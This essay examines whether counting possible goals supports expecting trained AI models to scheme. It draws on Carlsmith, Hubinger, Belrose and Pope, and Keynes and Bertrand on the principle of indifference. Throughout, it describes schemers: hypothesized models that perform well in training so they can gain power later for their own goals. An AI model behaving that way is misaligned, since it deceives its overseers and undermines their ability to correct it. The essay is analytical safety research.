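# The principle of indifference and the choice of measure over possible AI goals

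## The counting argument for scheming and the measure it needs

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Someone who has no evidence favoring any face of a die, for example, gives each of the six faces a probability of one sixth. Philosophers have disputed the principle since the nineteenth century, largely because the probabilities it assigns depend on how one lists the possibilities.

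The dispute has resurfaced in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from doing serious harm. Some researchers worry that a trained AI will be a schemer, an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later for some goal of its own. The counting argument for expecting this is that a huge variety of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few rather specific goals would make it perform well without scheming, so training probably produces a schemer. But this argument compares the sizes of two sets of goals, and a set of goals has no size until someone specifies how to weigh goals against each other.

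### Training and goals

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for each input depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. The weights are usually set by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which runs the network on a random batch of data, calculates which direction to adjust each weight to improve a score, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats with a new batch. Researchers in this area often use "reward" loosely to mean whatever feedback signal supplies the score.

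*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines an episode as the period over which training actively pressures the model, through reward, to get results. This may be longer than the unit engineers call an episode. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

SGD makes rewarded behavior more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, the resulting network has. Carlsmith assumes that the models are goal-directed, meaning that they are well understood as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. He adds that this assumption is not innocuous. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ascribe motivations to an AI as a way of predicting its outputs from its inputs, without claiming that any part of the network resembles a motivation. On either approach, counting goals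 requires first deciding what qualifies as a goal and when two descriptions refer to the same one. The goal space is the set of all goals under consideration once that is settled.

### The strict argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could get high reward in this training. A training saint wants what the developers reward, gold coins within the episode. A misgeneralized non-training-gamer wants something else that coincided with coins in training. If every gold object in training was a coin, for example, a model that wants gold things in general gets just as much reward, and it behaves differently only when it meets other gold things that are easier to get, such as gold cupcakes. A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands the training process and wants the reward itself. A schemer also understands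 the process but wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all of time. It collects coins because it expects good performance to leave it, or other AIs, with more power later. The usual reason is that training modifies a model that scores badly, possibly including its goals, but largely preserves the goals of a model that scores well.

The strict counting argument then runs as follows.

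1. Models other than schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of beyond-episode goals and still get high reward, provided that scheming really is a good strategy for achieving them.
3. In this sense, there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

Carlsmith points to earlier versions of the argument by the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu. The proviso in the second line is a substantial assumption, and much of his report examines it, but doubts about it concern schemers' incentives, not the counting.

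The strict counting argument counts only the goals that remain after selection for reward, and holds that schemers' goals outnumber the rest. A cruder argument would count all possible goals, note that hardly any of them are the intended goal, and conclude that training will miss it. Carlsmith compares the cruder argument to reasoning that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

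Carlsmith doubts the step from line 3 to line 4, and he offers two ways to read it. On the first reading, training is equally likely to produce any of the high-reward models, because they all get the same reward and do equally well by whatever else SGD tends to favor (its inductive biases). This is a factual claim about training, and he is not convinced that it is even approximately true, since schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might matter to training. On the second reading, training may well favor some models, but nobody knows which, so an observer should treat them all as equally likely to be favored. This is a claim about what to believe, and it applies the principle of indifference to individual models. But the observer's ignorance might just as well be about which *kind* of model training favors. In that case it is tempting to spread probability more evenly over the kinds,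 much as someone who doesn't know a friend's tastes might spread their guesses over cuisines rather than restaurants.

### Where the measure comes in

A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets, where the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up when the sets are combined. The obvious measure for the faces of a die is counting. The set of even faces has size 3, the set containing only the one has size 1, and the two together have size 4. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1, so dividing every count by six produces a probability measure. This is the uniform distribution on the faces, which anyone with no reason to favor a face should use under the principle of indifference.

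Counting points does not show that a longer stretch of a line segment is bigger than a shorter one. In a segment one metre long, the first 10 centimetres and the remaining 90 each contain infinitely many points, and one can pair the points of the short part with those of the long part, leaving none over. The long part is bigger only when we measure by length. A uniform distribution gives each stretch a probability equal to its share of the length, so a point chosen this way falls in the long part nine times out of ten. But length is a measure we add to the set of points, and nothing about the points themselves requires us to use it.

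Goals look more like points on the segment than like faces of a die. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not very well defined, and that in the abstract it seems infinite in a way that requires an actual measure, for which he uses "count" as a loose approximation. He adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so the settings could literally be counted. But many settings may realize the same goal, and some goals may have vastly more settings than others, so giving equal weight to each setting does not give equal weight to each goal. Whether SGD arrives at settings in proportion to their number is a separate question.

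It helps to write the step out. Let G be the set of goals that lead to high reward, S the schemers' goals within it, and N the rest. Line 3 of the argument amounts to μ(S) > μ(N) for some measure μ. Line 4 amounts to P(S) > P(N), where P is the probability that training ends with a goal in the set. The second follows from the first if P is proportional to μ, that is, if

P(A) = μ(A) / μ(G)

for every set A of goals in G that μ can measure. Lines 1 to 3 do not supply this. So the argument needs a measure at line 3, to give "more" a meaning, and it needs a reason at line 4 for thinking that the probabilities follow that particular measure.

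An example with invented numbers shows how much the second need matters. Suppose G contains 100 goals, 90 of them schemers' goals. With equal weights, the probability of a schemer is 90 percent. Now suppose training is twenty times as likely to land on each non-schemer's goal as on each schemer's goal. The schemers' goals then have a total weight of 90 and the other goals a total weight of 200, so the probability of a schemer falls to about 31 percent, although the count has not changed. Here line 3 is beyond dispute and line 4 is false. With infinitely many goals, line 3 is open to dispute as well.

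### The hazy argument

Carlsmith gives most weight to a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy. The possibility therefore deserves substantive weight unless there is a strong further explanation of why training won't select a schemer.

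Carlsmith prefers this version because it is weaker. It does not assume that every model is equally likely, and its conclusion is much weaker than "probably". It combines a rough sense of number with agnosticism about which kind of model training favors, so it allows that a modest amount of selection might overcome even a ratio of 2^100 to 1. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and half suspects that his intuition comes from having heard so much talk of misaligned AI, but he still gives it weight. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation and was trained with ordinary methods, and he attributes a good part of that figure to some argument of this kind.

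The hazy version of the argument still relies partly on the number of goals that lead to scheming. Carlsmith contrasts scheming with the case of a model that aims at reward because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. That is possible too, but he would not give it significant weight merely because he had no argument against it. It is one odd motive, whereas many different goals lead to scheming.

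A model could want a raise for any employee or group of employees, of any amount, in any month, so these goals have endless variants too. Treating them all as one small possibility, while treating paperclips, staples and happiness over all of time as a large one, requires a judgement of size. The hazy argument still needs this judgement, but a rough one is enough, which is a real advantage over the strict argument.

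### The charge of misapplied indifference

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack both versions of the argument. They open with a parody in which the same style of counting predicts that neural networks will memorize their training data and fail on anything new, which they mostly don't do in practice. They argue that the counting argument misapplies the principle of indifference. Inferring "networks are likely to have property X" from "more networks have property X" requires taking equal probability as the default, and they deny that this default is sound.

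Their case starts with dice, which land evenly because manufacturers build them to. The success of indifference with dice is therefore no evidence for it as a general rule of reasoning. Even with dice, it fails under a finer description that counts three-dimensional orientations instead of faces, because an even spread over orientations would leave many dice tilted on an edge or a corner. Under a coarser description, in which an event either happens or doesn't, indifference gives every event a probability of one half.

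The point about manufacture seems weaker than the point about descriptions. People assign equal probabilities in many cases that nobody designed. Someone who knows only that a lost key is under one of twelve identical flowerpots has no reason to favor any one of them, even though no manufacturer arranged the situation. Everyone would list the flowerpots the same way, but there is no agreed list of goals, so the point about descriptions still applies to them. Belrose also pressed this point in a forum comment, asking how anyone had established a measure on "mind-space" that was not totally arbitrary.

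Belrose and Pope also put the probability of schemers emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The failure of the counting argument is not enough to support that figure. If no measure over goals is justified, counting goals supports neither a high probability nor a low one. The 0.1 percent has to rest on evidence about what training favors, which they sketch only briefly.

Some defenders answered that the post had the wrong target. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter pointed out that Carlsmith explains the strict argument without endorsing it, and that he warns against applying anything like indifference without more reasoning about which networks training tends to produce. This reading of Carlsmith is correct, but it is a weaker defense of the hazy argument. The post's authors replied that the two versions differ little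 in structure, since both assume a more or less uniform distribution over the outcomes of training, and that the strict one is at least precise. Another participant, who likes a different kind of counting argument, said the post did not apply to that kind but granted that some people would make the simpler one.

Mallen and Shlegeris still list the variety of long-term motivations as a consideration in favor of scheming, and refer to Carlsmith for the sense in which schemers are more numerous. The objection to counting also persists. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares a count of goals to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa because the proportions depend on the projection. One defender in the Belrose and Pope discussion accepted that counting arguments always need some measure, but held that most goals are misaligned on every reasonable one. That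 claim is about all misaligned goals, not just schemers' goals, and it presupposes some way of telling which measures are reasonable.

Two questions therefore need answers before a count of goals can support a probability of scheming. The first is whether giving equal weight to goals has a definite meaning, so that two careful people would get the same numbers. If it does not, the second is whether anyone can show that one measure is right, or make the argument work without any measure.

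## How finely goals are divided

Without an agreed list of goals, equal weighting runs into trouble even when every list is finite.

### Keynes's examples

The economist John Maynard Keynes collected examples of this problem in chapter 4 of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). If we know nothing about a book's colour and therefore give "this book is red" a probability of one half, we must do the same for "this book is black" and "this book is blue". These probabilities add up to one and a half, but the book can have only one of these colours, so their total can't exceed one.

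Suppose we know nothing about the size or population of any country. The principle of indifference then makes a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. That makes him twice as likely to live in the British Isles, which contain both, as in France. But if we compare the British Isles with France directly, the principle makes them equally likely. Keynes found it implausible that the number of names we happen to know for parts of a region should be evidence about where someone lives.

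Each of these answers starts from a partition, a division of the possibilities into separate cells that cover them all. Equal weights on a different partition give a different answer. Keynes gives an example in which two cards, each from a different pack, lie face down, and you turn one over and find that it is black. If the four colour combinations (black-black, black-red, red-black and red-red) were equally likely, the probability that the other card is black is 1/2. If we instead give equal weight to "both black", "both red" and "one of each", the probability is 2/3, because you were certain to turn over a black card if both were black, but had only an even chance of doing so if the pair was mixed.

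Keynes favored 1/2 as the probability of "one of each". We know that "one of each" can come about in two ways and "both black" in only one, so our evidence for the two is not symmetrical. His general rule was that indifference applies to two alternatives only if, as far as we know, neither splits into two possible and incompatible alternatives of the same form. If we define "country" so that no country contains another, the British Isles no longer count as a country and the contradiction disappears.

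This rule disqualifies individual goals as well as kinds of model, such as schemers. "The model is a schemer" splits into "the model wants paperclips over all time", "the model wants staples over all time" and so on. That seems to favor the counting argument, because it suggests weighing individual goals instead of kinds. But "wants paperclips" also splits, into valuing every paperclip equally, caring a little less about each further paperclip, and preferring steel ones, and each of these is again a goal. Keynes saw that in some cases the alternatives can always be divided further, and he conceded that indifference gives no answer there. He solved some problems about points on a line by cutting the line into intervals of equal length, but that requires a unit of length, and goals have no such unit. He also held that many probabilities have no numerical value, so he could accept this result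 more easily than someone who needs a percentage.

Admitting only complete goals, each of which ranks every possible outcome, stops goals from splitting further, but the number of goals still depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Three outcomes have six strict rankings, and four have twenty-four. The same problem arises when researchers count the permutations of a goal.

### One set of goals, four answers

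Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of Carlsmith's three kinds of non-schemer has just one goal that leads to high reward: gold coins within the episode, gold things in general, and reward itself. Suppose also that schemers have 997 such goals, and that every cell of the partition gets equal weight.

| Partition | Schemer cells | Other cells | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer or not | 1 | 1 | 50% |
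| Carlsmith's four kinds of model | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Individual goals | 997 | 3 | 99.7% |
| The same, with each non-schemer's goal split into 1,000 variants | 997 | 3,000 | about 25% |

The variants in the last row are easy to construct. A model that values every coin equally and one that values each additional coin slightly less will both pick up every coin they can, so both get full reward. Varying how quickly the value of additional coins falls gives an unlimited number of variants.

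A defender of the count will object that the last row cheats, because it splits one side and leaves the other alone. This is fair. If each non-schemer's goal splits into k variants and each schemer's goal into m, the probability of a schemer is

997m / (997m + 3k),

and setting k equal to m brings back 99.7 percent. But why should k equal m? We would need to know that a small change in how much a model values its tenth coin is as big a difference between goals as the change from paperclips to staples. To say that two sets of goals have been cut equally finely, we already need some way of measuring them.

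The defender can do better by pairing each non-schemer's goal, such as coins within the episode discounted at some particular rate, with the same goal extended over all of time. Schemers then have a partner for every non-schemer's goal, plus all the goals about paperclips and staples. If each partner weighs at least as much as the goal it matches, schemers get at least half of the total weight, however finely the goals are divided. But the argument depends on the partners' weights, and a goal about all of time might well be harder for training to produce than one about the next few minutes. The argument also guarantees schemers only half of the weight, well below 99.7 percent.

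### Bob's dinner

Carlsmith compares kinds of model with cuisines in an example about Bob, who is going out to eat. Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he likes Mexican food better, he may go to a Mexican restaurant anyway. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants has some relevance, though, because a cuisine with more restaurants will vary more in quality.

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob, now with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 percent if each restaurant gets equal weight and 33 percent if each cuisine does. Carlsmith gives no figure but calls the probability "hefty", and he thinks it would be strange to feel confident that Bob went somewhere else. He grants that such cases get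 complicated and that "hefty" would be the wrong answer under some ways of dividing the possibilities.

Carlsmith then challenged the critics with an example. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer, most of us would start by putting the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass near one in a thousand. He asked the critics for an alternative account of how to reason in such cases, one that explains why we are inclined to spread probability out and also shows why doing so should not lead us to give substantial weight to scheming.

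A co-author of the post answered that a detective should use whatever is known about the townspeople, which will work better than spreading probability evenly over them. When an even spread over people does make sense, it is because we care about individuals and want to catch the murderer without convicting anyone innocent. We have no similar reason to prefer one way of dividing up goals.

This explains why the detective counts people and not surnames, but it leaves open what probability to give to scheming. Still, counting suits Carlsmith's examples better than it suits goals. Restaurants are separate places however we list them, and their number plausibly affects where Bob eats, because he passes more of the common kind. If one Chinese restaurant registered each of its tables as a separate business, the count would go up, but Bob would be no more likely to eat there. With goals, we have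 no independent way to tell whether a longer list contains more distinct goals or only divides the same ones more finely.

Carlsmith gives no formula for "hefty", but a simple way to model it is to average the answers from a coarse partition and a fine one. For Bob this gives 62 percent. For the invented goals in the table, averaging the first row with the third gives about 75 percent, and averaging the first with the last gives about 37 percent. This is a much smaller swing than before, and no amount of further splitting of the non-schemers' goals can bring the average below 25 percent. But the floor comes entirely from the half of the weight that rests on "schemer or not". If we put that half on Carlsmith's four kinds of model, the floor drops to 12.5 percent. So on this model the hazy argument does hold up better than the strict one, and what holds it up is the decision to treat scheming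 as one of a few kinds, not the number of schemers' goals. (Statisticians do have a method that gives the same answer under every partition, the imprecise Dirichlet model, but it returns a range of probabilities and not a single one.)

### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, counts three kinds of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. God wants people to follow the Bible, and three sorts of people do. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing what the Bible says, whatever that turns out to be. Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God is the prudent bet, follows it because he expects punishment otherwise. Similarly, a model might have the intended goal built in, aim at whatever some outside source specifies, or be a schemer.

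Hubinger thinks there is essentially one Christ, since there is only one way to be structured exactly as God is. There are more Luthers, because a Luther can point to different copies of the Bible or understand it in different but equivalent ways. There are a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything as long as they care about it over the long term. So specifying a Pascal probably takes fewer bits, or yes-or-no choices, than specifying a Luther or a Christ. Each time a class's share of the possibilities doubles, the number of bits needed to specify a member falls by one.

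These three numbers are counts of different kinds of things. Hubinger counts two Luthers with identical Bibles as two, but counts two Christs who store the same values in different parts of the brain as one, although in each case the two would do exactly the same things. Counting by internal structure throughout would give many Christs, and counting by behavior throughout would make Luthers with identical Bibles count as one.

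A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* raised a related objection, that "one Christ" is plainly wrong for real networks, because different settings of the weights can be equivalent. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Ten such units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. There is therefore more than one Christ, but this barely affects the comparison with schemers, because a schemer's network with the same layout has just as many rearrangements. Other kinds of duplication may be more common for one than for the other.

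Hubinger replied in that discussion that the indifference is over infinite strings of bits, read as programs, rather than over an arbitrary division of goals. The counting arguments Hubinger likes concern a network's parameters, not its outward behavior. This settles what to count, but it also changes the argument. Weighing each goal by the number of programs or parameter settings that produce it amounts to a theory of what training favors, and someone who has no idea what training favors has no reason to start there. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* itself soon moves from counting whole classes to comparing the simplest goal in each.

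### When two goals are the same

The right rule for when two goals are the same might settle how finely to divide them. Wording would not work as that rule, because "make paperclips" and "manufacture paperclips" would count as two goals, and Keynes's complaint about names for parts of the British Isles would apply to every goal on the list.

Dividing goals by behavior looks more promising, but we have to say in which situations. Hubinger's three kinds of model behave identically during training, so if we consider only training behavior, schemers and non-schemers fall into one cell and there is nothing to compare. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that any real difference between goals will show up in some possible situation, since a change of goal that never affected behavior would have no practical consequences. But if we consider every possible situation, wanting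 steel paperclips is a different goal from wanting paperclips in general, and we can keep dividing goals this way without end. Any rule between these two requires a list of situations, and a longer list will generally distinguish more goals.

The same post discusses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that raises doubt about whether goals are definite enough to be counted. A frog snaps at flies, and where it lives the small black dots in the air are nearly always flies. Fodor insisted that there had to be a fact about whether the frog is after flies or black dots. Belrose and Pope think that real representations are too fuzzy for that. If they are right, even the frog has no definite number of candidate goals.

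Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a more exact rule. We can treat two reward functions as the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order. A goal here is a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The reward function ranks policies by their expected total discounted reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

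Many reward functions that look different are the same by this rule. The simplest case is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gets extra reward for entering a state with high potential and loses reward for leaving it. Suppose γ is 0.9, one room has potential 10 and everywhere else has potential 0. Entering the room adds a reward of 9. Leaving on the next step brings a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of entry, so the agent gains nothing by going in and out. The added terms cancel in the same way along any path, and if the agent goes on forever, their discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum is the same for every policy, so the ranking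 of policies doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that positive scaling and potential shaping both preserve the best policy. They also showed that any other change can lead to worse policies, unless we assume something more about the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when we know how the environment works, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if we can turn one into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and one further change. This further change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, for example, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same effect on the ranking as rewards of 0 and 2.

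This is one of several principled ways to remove duplicates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that each choice of what has to stay the same produces its own partition of the reward functions. These partitions form a lattice, an ordering from finer to coarser in which some pairs are not comparable. For example, the classes are larger if only the best policies have to stay the same than if the whole ranking does. The classes also depend on the environment. The paper proves that two reward functions can agree completely in one environment and disagree without limit in another about actions whose effects are different there. This matters a good deal for scheming, because the goals in question are supposed to agree in training and disagree afterwards.

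Removing duplicates also doesn't tell us how much weight to give the remaining classes. Suppose a list contains five scaled copies of one reward function and a single copy of another. Weighting the entries equally gives the first goal 5/6 of the weight, which is unreasonable if the copies differ only in notation. Merging the copies and weighting the classes equally gives it 1/2, but this just applies the principle of indifference again, to the merged list. And if the copies were network settings that training could reach, merging them might discard what made the first goal more likely.

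Two reasonable rules for deciding when goals are the same can give different results even in a tiny example. Suppose an AI makes one choice among options a, b and c, and we use each rule to list each distinct goal once. If goals are the same when they rank the three options alike, allowing ties, there are 13 goals, and a is the only best option in 3 of them, or 23 percent. If goals are the same when they have the same best options, there are 7 goals, and a is the only best option in one of them, or 14 percent.

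If the AI can also choose by lottery, the strength of its preferences matters, and there are infinitely many classes even for three options. A distance between classes could supply weights through the volumes it gives to regions, but the weights would depend on which distance is used. Skalse and Abate define distances that are small exactly when optimizing one reward function in place of the other does little harm, even in the worst case. They prove that all such distances agree up to constant factors. This strongly limits how much the choice of distance affects which goals count as close together, but constant factors in distance can become enormous factors in volume. If switching from one distance to another doubles lengths in every direction in one region and leaves another region unchanged, then in a space with 100 dimensions the ratio of their volumes changes by a factor of 2^100.

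## Uniform weighting and the choice of parameters

Many differences between goals are matters of degree, such as how far into the future a goal reaches, or how quickly the value of each additional coin falls. Such goals can be labelled with numbers, which is called a parameterization. The usual replacement for equal weights is then a uniform distribution over these numbers. This solves the problem of splitting, since cutting an interval into smaller pieces doesn't change its total length. But the same goals can be numbered in different ways, and a distribution that is uniform under one numbering is usually not uniform under another.

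### The cube factory

A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about it. If we spread probability evenly over lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over volumes, which run from 0 to 1 cubic metre, the probability is 1/8, because a cube with a half-metre side has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre. If we spread it evenly over the area of a face, the probability is 1/4. The probability therefore depends on which quantity we choose, although the cubes are the same. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses this example with sides of up to two centimetres in the chapter *Indifference* of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), and gets the same three answers.

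The change-of-variables formula shows where the answers part. The density of a distribution at a point is the probability per unit of length there. Suppose that X has density p_X, and that Y is another label for the same possibilities, linked to X by a smooth one-to-one function. A short interval of X with width dx and the matching interval of Y with width dy contain exactly the same possibilities, so they must have the same probability. This means that p_Y(y)|dy| = p_X(x)|dx|, and therefore

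p_Y(y) = p_X(x) · |dx/dy|.

The factor |dx/dy| is the rate at which X changes as Y changes. If p_X is constant, p_Y is constant only if this factor is too, which means the graph of Y against X is a straight line. A uniform distribution therefore stays uniform if we change from metres to feet or measure from a different zero point, but not if we take cubes, logarithms or reciprocals. In the factory, the side is the cube root of the volume V, so the factor is 1/(3V^(2/3)), which is 4/3 at a volume of 1/8 and 1/3 at a volume of 1. Someone who is indifferent about lengths therefore gives smaller volumes a higher density, four times as high at 1/8 as at 1.

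The formula also works in the other direction. Any distribution over the cubes, however lopsided, is uniform under some label, as long as it is continuous and leaves no gaps. If each cube is labeled with the probability that a cube drawn from the distribution would be smaller, the labels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An instruction to spread probability evenly therefore rules out none of these distributions until someone specifies which label to use.

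### Bertrand's chords

The rule "use the simplest quantity" might settle the case of the cubes, presumably in favour of length, but it is harder to apply to a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889), where several quantities are about equally simple. A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. If we draw one at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The triangle's sides are half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre. Bertrand derived the probability in three ways.

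- **Endpoints.** Fix one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that one corner sits there. Let the other end be equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed corner. The probability is 1/3.
- **Distance from the centre.** Choose a radius, then choose a point on it uniformly, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
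- **Midpoint.** Choose a point uniformly from the area inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each of the three methods gives a different distribution over D, the chord's distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius. The second method makes D uniform. The third gives it a density of 2D, because there is less area near the centre than near the edge. The first gives it a density of 2/(π√(1 − D²)), which also favours chords near the edge, though less strongly overall.

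Each answer is right for some physical procedure. Spinning a pointer at the centre of the circle twice and joining the two points where it stops gives 1/3. Throwing long straws from far away at a small circle gives 1/2. Scattering grains of sand evenly over the disc and taking each grain as the midpoint of a chord gives 1/4.

Indifference seems to do much better in an older problem. Buffon, the eighteenth-century French naturalist, asked how often a needle dropped on a floor will cross one of a set of parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and we spread probability evenly over the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line, the answer is 1/π, or about 32 percent. Experiments agree very well with this. But van Fraassen points out that we could replace the angle with how far the needle extends across the lines, and an even spread over that quantity gives 25 percent.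 He prefers the angle because the answer shouldn't depend on which way the lines run, and only an even spread over the angle respects this. The needle problem therefore has a physical symmetry to guide the choice of description and an experiment to check the result, but there is no obvious counterpart to that symmetry for goals.

### A goal's time horizon

A particularly important feature of a goal for scheming is its time horizon, or how far into the future it extends. In an invented example, an episode lasts 100 hours, and a goal's time horizon T, measured in hours from the start of the episode, lies between 1 and 10,000 (about fourteen months). The goal is a beyond-episode goal if T is greater than 100. If we know nothing else about T, we could spread probability evenly over T, its logarithm or the rate 1/T.

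| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Density over T is proportional to | Probability that T > 100 | Probability that T > 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 99% | 90% |
| log T | 1/T | 50% | 25% |
| 1/T | 1/T² | 1% | 0.09% |

Of the 9,999 hours between the limits, 9,900 lie beyond the episode. The logarithm of T to base 10 runs from 0 to 4, and the episode ends at 2, so half of that range lies beyond the episode. The rate 1/T runs from 0.0001 to 1, and beyond-episode goals have rates below 0.01, so they take up 0.0099 of the range's total length of 0.9999.

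The second column, which comes from the change-of-variables formula, shows how the three distributions differ. In the first row, the hour around T = 1,000 is as probable as the hour around T = 10. In the second row it is a hundredth as probable, and in the third row a ten-thousandth.

There is a case for each of these parameters as the natural choice. T is measured in hours, as on a clock. The logarithm suits anyone who thinks of horizons in terms of hours, days, weeks and months, since it makes the step from 10 hours to 100 as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. Reinforcement learning in effect uses the rate 1/T. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor γ for each hour of delay. The weights it gives to successive hours (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1 − γ), and practitioners often treat this sum as the agent's effective horizon. If we take T to be this sum, then γ = 1 − 1/T, and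 a uniform distribution over γ is also uniform over 1/T. An engineer who spreads probability uniformly over γ from 0 to 0.9999 will therefore give horizons of more than 100 hours a probability of only about one percent.

The 50 percent figure depends on the shortest and longest horizons chosen, so it is not a neutral middle value. With a uniform distribution over log T, raising the longest horizon to a million hours, or about 114 years, increases the probability of a beyond-episode goal to 67 percent. Keeping the longest horizon at 10,000 hours and lowering the shortest to one minute reduces the probability to 35 percent.

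The last column is there because a beyond-episode goal is not enough to make a model a schemer. A goal that expires an hour after the episode ends gives a model very little reason to seek power. If scheming is worthwhile only for goals with horizons over 1,000 hours, the highest answer in the table is a thousand times the lowest, instead of a hundred times.

### Applying Bertrand's problem to AI

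*Counting arguments in AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 22 May 2026, uses Bertrand's chords to criticize arguments that a superintelligent AI would probably have goals incompatible with human survival. It argues that "random" has no meaning until we know something about the sampling process. To count goals, we must replace a strange and complicated future mind with a much simpler description, such as a goal together with a model of the world, just as the third derivation replaces a chord with its midpoint. An even spread over these simple descriptions may be very different from the real distribution over minds. In the comments, the author accepted that counting arguments should provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems.

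One commenter objected that AI differs from Bertrand's problem in an important way. Bertrand's question leaves the sample space open, but for real AI systems there is a fact about the sample space, and we are merely uncertain about it. (The commenter added that friendly goals would be rare in almost any such space, which is a separate claim.)

The objection is right that a given training process, with its own sources of randomness, produces each kind of goal with some definite frequency. So the question of how likely the process is to produce a beyond-episode goal has an answer, unlike Bertrand's question. But we don't know the answer, and the counting argument was supposed to be a basis for our beliefs until we do. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a chord came from a spinner or from scattered sand is uncertain about a fact, and still needs some way to choose between 1/3 and 1/4.

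The post's author agreed that there is a fact of the matter and said that people should investigate it directly. The author suggested that, of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produced legs quite readily. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the example illustrates the logic but isn't evidence for it. Still, the author was right to focus on the selection process.

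Another commenter noted that people who start from different methods can still agree once they have enough data about a particular chord. The same should hold for time horizons. If we could repeatedly observe how far ahead a model's goals reach, the three distributions in the table would converge, because each gives some probability to every horizon in the range.

A schemer is hard to identify from its performance in training because the other high-reward models perform well too. By Bayes' rule, we update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The starting odds of a beyond-episode goal are 100 to 1 if T is uniform, 1 to 1 if log T is uniform, and 1 to 100 if 1/T is uniform. If models with either kind of goal behave in the same way, the likelihood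 ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however long we observe them. If we instead found evidence that was a hundred times likelier given a goal confined to the episode, perhaps by examining the network's internal workings, the three probabilities of a beyond-episode goal would fall to 50 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent. These still differ enormously, and the choice of parameter would matter until we had much more evidence of the same strength.

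### Is the principle inconsistent?

Van Fraassen argues that the cube factory is enough to show that the principle of indifference cannot be a rule for assigning initial probabilities. In his view, the principle is attractive because problems that are essentially the same must have the same solution. The questions about length, area and volume differ only in wording, but applying the principle to them gives different answers, so it violates the requirement that made it attractive.

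He takes attempts to repair the principle seriously. For quantities with a natural zero, such as length and mass, we might spread probability evenly over the logarithm, so that the choice of unit makes no difference. This works surprisingly well. If we know that a cube's side is between 1 and 3 centimetres, the probability that it is below 2 is log 2/log 3, or 63 percent. The probability that the area of a face is below 4, given that it is between 1 and 9, is also 63 percent, because squaring a number doubles its logarithm and the factor of two cancels. Similarly, spreading probability evenly over log T or over log(1/T) gives 50 percent in the time-horizon example.

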